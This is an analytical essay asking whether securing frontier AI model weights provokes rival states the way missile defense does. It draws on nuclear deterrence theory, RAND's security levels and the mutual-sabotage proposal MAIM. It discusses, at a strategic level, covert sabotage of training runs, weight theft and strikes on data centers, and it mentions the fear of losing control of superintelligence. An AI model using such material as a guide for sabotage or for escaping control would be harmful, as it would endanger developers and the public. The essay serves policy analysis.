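# Where the missile defense analogy breaks down for AI model weight security

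## Missile defense, model weights and the comparison between them

A missile defense system can make a nuclear-armed rival less safe even though it only fires at incoming missiles. If one country can stop another's missiles, the other can no longer deter an attack by threatening to hit back. Some analysts suggest that a country that shields its most advanced AI projects from rival states might alarm those states for much the same reason.

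People often use "hardening" to mean protecting an AI project from theft, spying, sabotage or bombing, which causes confusion because these are different kinds of protection. Weight security is the part that stops anyone from copying or taking a model's weights without permission. Whether the comparison with missile defense extends to weight security depends on facts about AI models and ideas from nuclear strategy.

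### What a thief gets, and what a thief still lacks

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialized chips, and training adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. The result is a very large file. Whoever copies the file can run the model without training it, and the owner still has the original.

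The American nonprofit research organization RAND singled out the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because a model's weights put the results of many expensive inputs in one file. By estimates at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

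The thief also escapes the owner's controls. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, explains in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that neither precaution works after a theft, because nobody monitors a private copy and further training can remove the refusals.

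Besides the weights, a thief needs chips, a few people who understand machine learning, and the model's architecture, meaning the structure the numbers fit into, though the weights themselves may reveal much of it. Nevo calls the computing cost of running a stolen model negligible, which seems right for a small group that wants to do one terrible thing with it. A state that wants AI to do a large share of its economic or military work would need many more chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that national power will depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. A state that is short of chips could steal an excellent model and still be unable to run many copies of it.

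Nor does the thief get the next model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, separate stealing a model from stealing the know-how behind it. Stolen weights give an immediate capability that the thief can use and adapt. Stolen know-how, such as a better training method, helps with every later model, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. (The separation isn't perfectly clean, since weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.)

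Stolen weights also lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. If a thief stole a model that cost $200 million to train, a competent developer could reproduce it two years later for something on the order of $25 million, assuming chip prices didn't change. Nevo thinks this loss of value matters when the concern is competition between countries, though even then a theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less when the concern is a weapon or a cyberattack, because a model that can help someone do terrible harm can still do so after its maker releases a better one.

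### The five Security Levels

RAND's report also introduced a scale for weight security, running from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and RAND defines each by the attackers whom a system at that level should be able to stop:

- SL1 likely stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random.
- SL2 likely stops most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers who put in moderate effort.
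- SL3 likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The weaker wording for SL5 is deliberate. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with the means then available and expected it to require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since provided the first revision of a standard for that level, and it keeps the word "plausibly" in its definition.

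### Striking second

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has attacked it first. Owning nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee this. The journalist Richard Rovere suggested that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be on the order of one in a million. On his account, deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive the worst attack the enemy could make.

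Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliating force. It has to be affordable and safe to keep in peacetime, survive the attack, get the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the enemy's defenses and destroy its targets. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming missiles, makes those defenses harder to penetrate. The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, which is why a mediocre shield can matter so much.

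Suppose state A has 100 warheads, and state B can destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack. B also has an ABM system that intercepts 80% of whatever A launches. The number of warheads that get through in retaliation is the arsenal, times the share that survives, times the share that penetrates:

100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2

| What happens | Warheads A launches | Warheads that reach B |
|---|---|---|
| A launches first, B has no shield | 100 | 100 |
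| A launches first, B has the shield | 100 | about 20 |
| B strikes first, B has no shield | 10 | 10 |
| B strikes first, B has the shield | 10 | about 2 |

Against A's full arsenal the shield is close to useless. Twenty nuclear warheads would still land, and B would be in ruins. After a first strike the same shield lets about two through, and if each interception is a separate 80% chance, there is roughly one chance in nine that none gets through at all. B's leaders might talk themselves into accepting that. (A real shield would also have a limited stock of interceptors, so it would probably do worse than 80% against a hundred warheads while coping with ten, which sharpens the contrast.)

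Before B built the shield, A could count on ten warheads getting through after the worst possible attack. To get back to ten by adding warheads, A would need 500, assuming that B could still destroy nine in ten. A could instead protect its missiles better, since ten would again get through if half of the original 100 survived. Or A could plan to launch early in a crisis, before B's attack arrives, so that about twenty warheads land instead of two. Planning to launch early is the most dangerous option. A also did better by launching first when there was no shield, but ten surviving warheads may have been enough to let it wait.

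The 1972 ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against ballistic missiles and held each to two limited sites. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it was meant to preserve mutual vulnerability, so that fear of retaliation would keep either side from striking first.

### The security dilemma, punishment and denial

A's predicament is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows and only a criminal has reason to mind. States often have no such harmless option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies.

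Weight security looks purely defensive, like bars on a window. An ABM system does too at first glance, but Jervis counts city defenses as mainly offensive. When two states keep the peace by holding each other's cities hostage, a state that can protect its own cities gains the freedom to threaten the other. He counts stronger missile silos as purely defensive because they don't make a first strike any easier. For this reason, some arms controllers opposed ABM systems around cities but favored them around missile fields. The interceptors might be identical, but the two deployments differed in whether they protected a state's people from retaliation or its ability to retaliate.

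Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening retaliation, while deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a journal article on denial strategies, credits the distinction to Glenn Snyder, who set out to combine deterrence and defense in a single theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

A second-strike capability deters by threatening punishment, while weight security, if it deters at all, deters by denial. An intelligence agency that expects to fail may not try to steal the weights. An ABM system also works by denial, and it causes a problem in the warhead example because B's defense weakens A's ability to retaliate.

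### The comparison as an argument

The worry about missile defense can be set out in four steps:

1. A protective measure removes a vulnerability.
2. A rival was relying on that vulnerability for its own safety.
3. The rival infers that the protected state is making a bid for dominance.
4. The rival reacts by attacking, sabotaging, racing or retaliating.

In the warhead example, A was relying on B's exposure to a weakened retaliatory strike, and B's shield removes that exposure. The inference about dominance needs more explanation, because B might want only safety. Jervis gives several cases of statesmen drawing such an inference. In January 1939, for example, Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked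 why it wanted more arms.

Chamberlain had good grounds for suspicion, but Jervis warns that such inferences can be wrong, particularly because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A government that wrongly believes it has seen proof of aggression will then arm with less restraint. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, ties this to his spiral model, which helps explain how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

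A protective measure is provocative if it makes a rival more willing to attack, sabotage, race or retaliate. Diplomatic complaints are weaker evidence of provocation, because a government can object loudly to a measure and then accept it.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply this argument to AI. Rivals would fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist effectively. Under the deterrence regime they propose, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seeks such a lead. Fortifying data centers against attack corresponds to building an ABM system, and they recommend formal understandings between states not to do it. They think even rumors of fortification could be enough to make rivals fear such a lead.

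There are two proposed reasons for thinking that securing model weights is less provocative than fortifying a data center against attack. The first is that weight security keeps a rival from gaining something by theft but doesn't disarm it. A state that tries to steal a model and fails still has everything it had before, including its nuclear forces, whereas an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system threatens a capability the rival already has. This is an objection to the second step of the analogy, that the rival was relying on the vulnerability for its safety.

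The other reason is that weights are commercial property, and both criminals and states want them. An ABM system has few conceivable targets besides another state's missiles. A company whose weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars has to guard against extortion gangs, industrial spies and its own staff, so it would want strong security even if no government were hostile. A rival that knows this has less reason to make the third step's inference, that strong security is a sign of a bid for dominance.

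The possibility of sabotage may make weight security resemble missile defense again. Suppose states do depend on being able to cripple a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous. A hacker inside a developer's network, or an employee recruited by a foreign agency, might copy the weights or corrupt them. Hendrycks and colleagues put weight theft on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 that would protect American AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage together. If the defenses that stop theft also stop sabotage, then weight security would take away something rival states were counting on for their own safety, whatever its purpose.

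## Deterrence theory: losing a stolen gain versus losing the power to retaliate

Suppose state A from the warhead example also has an AI industry about a year behind state B's, and A's spies estimate a 60% chance of copying B's best model. B can build the missile shield, or it can secure its weights well enough to cut A's chance of stealing them to 5%. The theft figures are only for illustration.

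| | Before | After B builds the shield | After B secures its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads A owns | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Warheads that reach B if B strikes first | 10 | about 2 | 10 |
| A's own best model | a year behind B's | a year behind B's | a year behind B's |
| A's chance of copying B's best model | 60% | 60% | 5% |

B's missile defense leaves A with all its warheads but reduces the damage they could do in retaliation. B's weight security changes only the last row of the table, A's chance of copying a model that B made.

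The nuclear case and the weight security case differ more in why A wanted B to be vulnerable than in what A owned. A needed B's cities exposed so that B wouldn't dare attack, whereas it apparently wanted B's weights exposed so that it could get a valuable model cheaply. Ownership explains little of the difference, because A never owned B's cities any more than it owned B's weights. A does own an intelligence service, with hackers, tools for breaking into networks and perhaps a paid informant inside B's leading AI company. Weight security limits what A can do with these, much as the shield limits what A can do with its warheads.

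### What the rival expected to have

Whether A has lost anything also depends on the baseline. Baldwin's *The Power of Positive Sanctions* uses what the target expected when the other side acted. By that measure, a man who expected a $200 bonus and gets $100 hasn't been rewarded, even if his employer thinks he has. Withholding a reward punishes only someone who was counting on it, so "no bonus unless you work hard" is a threat the day before Christmas bonuses usually arrive and something much weaker the day after.

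When a theft is blocked, A loses nothing it already owns except what it spent on the operation. If A expected to be able to steal the weights, it also loses that option, which may be valuable.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, express this mathematically. In their model, people care about both an outcome and how it compares with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 experiences $50,000 as a loss. If people were unsure what would happen, they compare the outcome with each possibility they had in mind, weighted by how likely they thought it was.

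Say that B's model is worth V to A, that A thought it would get the model with probability p, and that a loss weighs λ times as much as a gain of the same size. In the simplest version of the model, the sense of loss when A gets nothing is:

λ × p × V

Let V be 10 and λ be 2. If A gave theft a 5% chance of success, its sense of loss is 1. At 60% it is 12, and at 100% it is 20, which is also what A would feel on losing something worth 10 that it already had and expected to keep. The model therefore has no sharp line between a forgone gain and a loss. Owning something is roughly the case where p is 1, and a rival that is very confident in its hackers is close to that case.

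China may have had grounds for such confidence. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. But it also says that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. That is only weak evidence against theft, since a successful spy keeps quiet. Still, if a government hasn't yet stolen a frontier model, it can't have grown used to having one.

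Baldwin points out that people come to expect rewards they have received, so a reward today can make withholding it a threat later. A government whose spies kept delivering, as Soviet spies did with American atomic secrets, would come to count on the next delivery. This suggests that weight security provokes less if it is in place before theft becomes routine. Announcing it in advance might help less than one would hope, at least at first, because people in Kőszegi and Rabin's model judge outcomes by the expectations they held a little while ago. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-awaited $100 isn't coming still feels the loss.

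### Why a forgone gain might provoke less

Prospect theory, the psychological theory on which Kőszegi and Rabin build, also holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept risks when they stand to lose (Levy, 2003, *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science*). This claim bears more directly on war, because attacking a nuclear-armed state is an enormous gamble. If governments behave the same way, a government that believes it is losing its ability to retaliate will find that gamble more attractive than one that has merely missed out on a model.

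Some evidence suggests that governments behave this way. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301, the US law for retaliating against unfair foreign trade practices. It found that American policymakers were more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when pursuing a gain. This lends some support to the claim that weight security is less provocative, but the study covers only one country's trade policy, and nobody in those disputes was contemplating an attack.

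Levy also discusses conceptual and methodological problems in applying the theory to politics. An obvious difficulty here is finding out what a government expected. An intelligence chief who promised the leadership a copy of B's model will see a failed theft as a loss, while a finance minister who never heard of the operation won't. Outsiders can rarely tell which of them has more influence on the leader.

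### The baseline that the security dilemma uses

A government can be bitterly disappointed by a measure and still be safe. The security dilemma is about whether the measure leaves a rival less safe than it was before, so how much the rival owned or hoped to steal matters only if it affects the rival's safety.

Jervis argues that the basic premise of the security dilemma no longer applies when a state's protection gives it no capability to attack, which seems true of better locks on a file. But he adds that a state that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than the others can use its safety as a base for exploiting them, and that fixed defenses can free a state to be aggressive elsewhere. He cites Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister looked forward to finishing the fortifications on Germany's western border. The minister said that once the countries of central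 Europe saw that France couldn't enter Germany, they would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. Although the forts couldn't move, they made it harder for France to help those countries.

Securing weights might work like those forts if B did it to protect a project that could eventually overpower A. A would then object to the project itself, and the security would make the problem worse.

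It also matters why A wanted the weights. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the standard advice says to deter, from insecure ones, with which the security dilemma arises. If A wanted B's model to undercut B's companies or break into B's networks, its disappointment is no reason for B to weaken its security. A has a better complaint if it wanted the model so that B couldn't dominate it. Unfortunately, the hacking would look the same in either case, and a single government could easily have both motives.

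### Theft as insurance

The best argument that weight security makes rivals less safe is that it stops them from catching up through theft. If a country that has fallen behind can copy the leader's model, the leader never gets far enough ahead to dominate it, so the country has less reason to attack.

Wildeford and Delaney make the first half of this argument in response to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose case for mutual sabotage depends on the idea that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far beyond human ability, could dominate all the others. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between states would grow that large, partly because someone could steal the ASI. Theft might keep China competitive even if its own AI industry couldn't keep up.

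The second half comes from Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. Delaney writes that the size of the gap matters more than who builds ASI first, since getting there a week earlier wouldn't make anyone supreme. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, so that a small lead becomes a huge one. But if the country behind can still steal weights "deep into the intelligence explosion", there may never be a large lead, and so no need to attack first. Delaney offers this as a reason why China might refrain from sabotage, and doesn't endorse every argument in the review. (A reader's comment under the earlier essay describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage in itself, because it narrows the gap.)

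This easily becomes a case against weight security, though neither essay presents it as one. If a rival stays calm because it can steal the weights, securing them should make it less calm.

Jervis's theory supports this reasoning. He thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, while fragile ones have to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. His example is the American debate over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A state that can copy its rival's newest model within a month has the kind of margin the opponents believed in.

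In the blog post *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan considers two extremes. In a maximally insecure world, anyone can steal any model as soon as someone trains it. Training then brings no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone invests, and human-level AI arrives only if a rich group decides to build it for everyone's benefit. In a maximally secure world, where models can't be stolen, whoever builds human-level AI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries have a huge incentive to race. Jordan accepts that the real world lies between the two, but thinks each step toward security makes racing more attractive.

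Jordan also notes that governments could very likely steal the leading companies' models already, so by this reasoning investors should be holding back, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Jordan doesn't resolve this. A likely explanation is that theft by a foreign intelligence agency does little damage to sales. The agency wouldn't sell subscriptions to American businesses, and a competitor that openly sold a stolen model would soon face legal action. A company can therefore make money from a model that a foreign government has copied, but a government can't get a military advantage over a rival that has the same model. Jordan's argument thus seems stronger for states than for companies.

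Even for states, theft could speed up a race. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and make racing worse. This needn't contradict the insurance argument, because theft affects the two sides differently. The country behind has less to fear. The leader might spend six months on safety testing if its two-year lead were secure, but is less likely to if theft could erase that lead overnight. Jordan would expect the leader to invest less when it can't keep what it builds, but that $40 billion suggests that weak security hasn't discouraged the leaders from investing so far.

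Jordan sets aside the danger that criminals or terrorists will misuse stolen models, and says that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger case for security. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to stay exposed to one another's sabotage, also want to keep dangerous weights away from rogue actors. So the insurance argument could at most justify leaving weights within reach of the most capable states while keeping everyone else out. Even that adds risk, because someone else could steal the weights from any state that had stolen them.

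### When the insurance would pay out

Stolen weights protect a rival only if the rival has enough chips to run them, can still steal late in the race, and would otherwise face a leader with a decisive advantage.

Chips are the most immediate problem. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models. Suppose B has five million AI chips and A has half a million. Even if A steals B's model perfectly, it can run only a tenth as many copies. If both use their copies for AI research, B has ten times as many researchers of the same quality and immediately starts to regain its lead.

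A could still study what B's model is capable of and use a modest number of copies to find security holes in its own networks before B does. That might protect A against a surprise cyberattack, though probably not against B outproducing it.

If A lacks the chips to make full use of a stolen model, securing B's weights removes little of A's safety and shouldn't provoke it much. But A could never rely much on theft for protection, so whatever reasons it had for attacking B's project remain, whether or not the weights are secure. Russia may be in this position. Delaney suggests that it has more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete, and a country that far behind would struggle to make full use of a stolen model.

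Timing is harder to judge. Stolen weights lose value over time, and they would lose it much faster in an intelligence explosion. If B's automated researchers made a year's worth of ordinary progress every month, a copy that A stole three months ago would be behind by three years of ordinary progress. A would have to keep stealing, and the last few thefts would matter most.

Those thefts are also the most likely to fail. Wildeford and Delaney say that large AI-driven advances in cyberattack or cyberdefense could change their judgment that theft is feasible. If the advances favor defense, B will use its best models to guard their own weights, and A will lose the ability to steal them just when A needs it. Weight security today would then only make A lose that ability sooner.

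Ending access earlier could be dangerous or helpful. A government that sees its access about to end may decide to act while it still can, just as A might be tempted to act before B finishes building a missile shield. But if access ends while B is only a few months ahead, A has time to buy chips and train better models of its own. If it ends in the middle of an intelligence explosion, A may have only weeks. This is another reason for a leader that will eventually secure its weights to do it early.

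The remaining condition is that B's lead would be decisive without theft. Both essays give reasons to doubt this. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind and that progress was coming at a manageable pace. They also think a country without ASI could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability. Delaney adds that states can keep the systems that control their nuclear weapons physically disconnected from outside networks, which makes them hard to hack. In Delaney's view, even exotic schemes, such as using tiny drones to jam missile launchers with small explosions, would be unlikely to disable every weapon, and dozens of warheads might survive.

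If that's right, A's real protection is its own nuclear arsenal. Without the chance to steal B's model, A would lose money, influence, and perhaps a good deal of pride, but it wouldn't be at B's mercy. Weight security would then only deny A a gain.

A's leaders might not see it that way. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops ASI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead in AI could compound quickly enough to undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. A government that believes this will feel threatened by secure weights even if its missiles would actually keep it safe.

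The insurance argument therefore applies only to a rival with plenty of chips, continuing access to the leader's newest weights, and a well-founded fear of being dominated without them. Weight security takes real protection away from such a rival, so the comparison with missile defense is fairly accurate. China comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it is short of chips.

Instead of responding with force, a rival in that position might race harder and take less care, which also counts as provocation. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' positions in the race affected their willingness to choose unsafe development, while their general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict it.

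### Insurance without theft

A leader that wanted to secure its weights without alarming such a rival could try to replace what theft provided. Theft gives a rival the use of the model and knowledge of how far ahead the leader is. There are proposals for supplying each separately.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules. A leading developer could install its model on chips that another state controls. That state could use the model privately, and the developer couldn't cut off its access, but the state couldn't copy the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. This would be better than theft in some ways, since it is legal and doesn't depend on a spy's luck. It wouldn't solve the shortage of chips, though, and the leader would have to keep installing new models for the arrangement to keep working as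 insurance, which a leader that hoped to dominate would presumably stop doing.

Knowledge of what a model can do may be easier to share than its weights. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers who can each either race or hold to a slower pace. For some levels of risk, both can sustain the slower pace only if the lag between what a developer builds internally and what others can observe is below a certain limit. When the lag is short, a developer that secretly speeds up gains little, because its rival soon starts racing too. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag by reporting what unreleased models can do. They could do this without the weights leaving the company.

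Without such an arrangement, tighter security could leave rivals unsure about each other's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that AI projects need robust protection against theft by states, and that theft would complicate global coordination. But it lists as an open question whether security is bad because it restricts what other countries can see.

Very tight security might also make the leader's project easier to destroy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to ASI, predicts that protecting weights from states would require extreme centralization, leaving the project more exposed to a single military attack. If a rival could no longer steal the model, bombing the site might be its easiest remaining way to stop the project.

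## Mutual-sabotage theory: whether hardening AI projects resembles missile defense

The comparison with missile defense comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states keep each other safe by being able to wreck each other's AI projects.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with why a state would fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival might succeed and use the system to dominate other states, or it might lose control of the system, which would threaten every country, including the rival itself. Either prospect gives other states a strong reason to sabotage the project. States that know this don't have much reason to start such a project.

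Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the proposal's critics and expand on its premise. They expect a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than its rivals, perhaps to the point of undermining nuclear deterrence. Promises wouldn't help much, because Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", AI research done entirely by AI systems, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

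The attacks that states would threaten form a ladder, from mild to severe:

| Rung | Example | What would protect a project |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with weights or training data, or secretly degrading a training run | Network security, staff vetting |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data center by hacking, without hiding it | Network security, backup systems |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on data centers | Bunkers, air defenses, spreading the work over many sites |
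| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Ordinary military defenses |

Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it's willing to go further.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could carry out such attacks today, and Hendrycks and Khoja explain why. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centers that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would be putting into better models.

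MAIM stops working if a state closes off the weaknesses that expose its AI projects to sabotage, so "Superintelligence Strategy" compares fortified data centers to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. That comparison concerns protection from sabotage and attack, not preventing people from copying weights, so it needs further argument before it applies to weight security. The paper also calls for developers to keep weights away from terrorists.

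### From fortified data centers to secure weights

A reader's comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends MAIM and describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage. The commenter reasons that a state is endangered by the gap between its AI capabilities and its rival's, which it can narrow either by setting the leader back or by catching up. The commenter therefore counts making projects harder to spy on or steal from as one of the changes that could erode mutual vulnerability.

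Hendrycks and Khoja also mention theft when they discuss what happens if states can't cooperate. They say a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is about as close as MAIM's defenders come to saying that weight security could start a war.

But theft addresses only one of the two fears that motivate MAIM, the fear of domination, while sabotage could address both. Theft may even make the other fear, an accident, more likely to come true, because two governments would then be running a system that neither fully controls. Sabotage also threatens to make the leader's investment worthless, whereas a leader whose weights have leaked still has its model and can keep going.

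Delaney treats theft as an alternative to sabotage. Delaney counts attacks as MAIM only if they set American AI development back by at least six months. The list of such attacks runs from cyberattacks through the assassination of leading researchers to nuclear detonations high above the United States, but it doesn't include theft. Delaney lists theft among the reasons China might not bother with sabotage, which is the insurance argument again.

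A rival that could no longer steal the leader's weights but could still cripple its data centers would therefore keep the protection that MAIM is supposed to provide. Without theft as a milder option, it might cripple the data centers sooner. That is a reason for concern, but the deterrent would still work, whereas an ABM system would undermine it.

The bigger problem is that defenses against theft can also keep out spies and saboteurs. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney suggests not pursuing SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. Rivals could then see more of what was going on inside a project, and their cyberattacks would work better, so they'd be less likely to resort to missiles. (Delaney isn't recommending this to everyone. People who prefer the race get roughly the opposite advice, which is to harden data centers against attack in advance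 and commit to severe retaliation.)

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a mutual-sabotage regime would need security strong enough to keep weights from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. This would be somewhere around SL3 on RAND's scale. At SL4, the first level designed with leading intelligence agencies in mind, states would start to lose that access. The paper also raises the questions of whether states could agree to ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines, and what a palatable version of putting bombs under each other's data centers would look like.

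It's hard to let a rival monitor an AI project without also letting it learn how to advance its own. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary on MAIM, notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing secrets to get there first. Suppose A's spies enter B's network to find out whether B is close to superintelligence, and they also steal B's training methods. Weak security that was meant to keep both sides calm would then have helped A reach superintelligence sooner.

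Outside evaluators could report what a model can do without exposing its weights, so SL5 leaves a rival uninformed mainly when hacking was the rival's best source of information. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and other verification to eventually supplement espionage. If that happened, states would have much less reason to leave their networks open to spies, though they might still have to leave them open to saboteurs.

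### Whether rivals could rely on sabotage anyway

Weight security can take away a rival's threat of sabotage only if that threat was workable, and several critics doubt that any state has a workable one.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A "red line" here is the act that would trigger a response.

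1. Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It has a credible ability to carry out its threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Weight security affects monitoring and the ability to carry out the threat most directly, and MIRI thinks MAIM is already weak on both.

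Monitoring might fail because an intelligence recursion could move too fast for anyone to notice it and respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack by itself. Even the company training a model often can't predict how capable it will be. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

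Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid.

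That example differs from the AI case because everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. If a company starts a recursion inside a closed data center, its rivals may not know. A vague threat can make a leader cautious about crossing a line, but it doesn't help others detect that the leader has crossed it.

As for the ability to sabotage, MIRI expects attacks to delay a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Missiles and drones would have trouble hitting enough of a large, scattered stock of chips. (In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, too, sabotage slowed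 AI projects down but didn't halt them.)

MAIM is supposed to deter by denial, because a state won't start a project that it expects to fail. If sabotage only causes delays, a state that thinks world dominance is at stake may accept them. Its rivals would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and threats aimed at especially risky methods could push it toward safer ones.

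The commentary in AI Frontiers gives reasons to doubt that states would attack the right project at the right time. Governments can count chips and data centers, but new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less than American frontier models. Progress may also come in bursts and at dozens of scattered sites.

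A government could misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new architecture until it was too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They're probably right, but governments would still struggle to tell which projects to sabotage.

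Satellites can photograph a data center but not an algorithm. The evidence that would best distinguish an alarming project from an ordinary one is inside the developer's network, so the strong network security used to protect model weights would also hide that evidence, leaving a rival that already knows little with even less information.

Delaney puts numbers on the question. They are personal judgments, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

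- There's a 70% chance, as mentioned earlier, that China will expect to be disempowered.
- If it does, there's a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If they do, there's a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney gives about a one-in-four chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. A commenter on the essay put the chance near 60% for the milder kinds of sabotage. The commenter also thought the three steps were closely related, in which case multiplying separate guesses for each may mislead.

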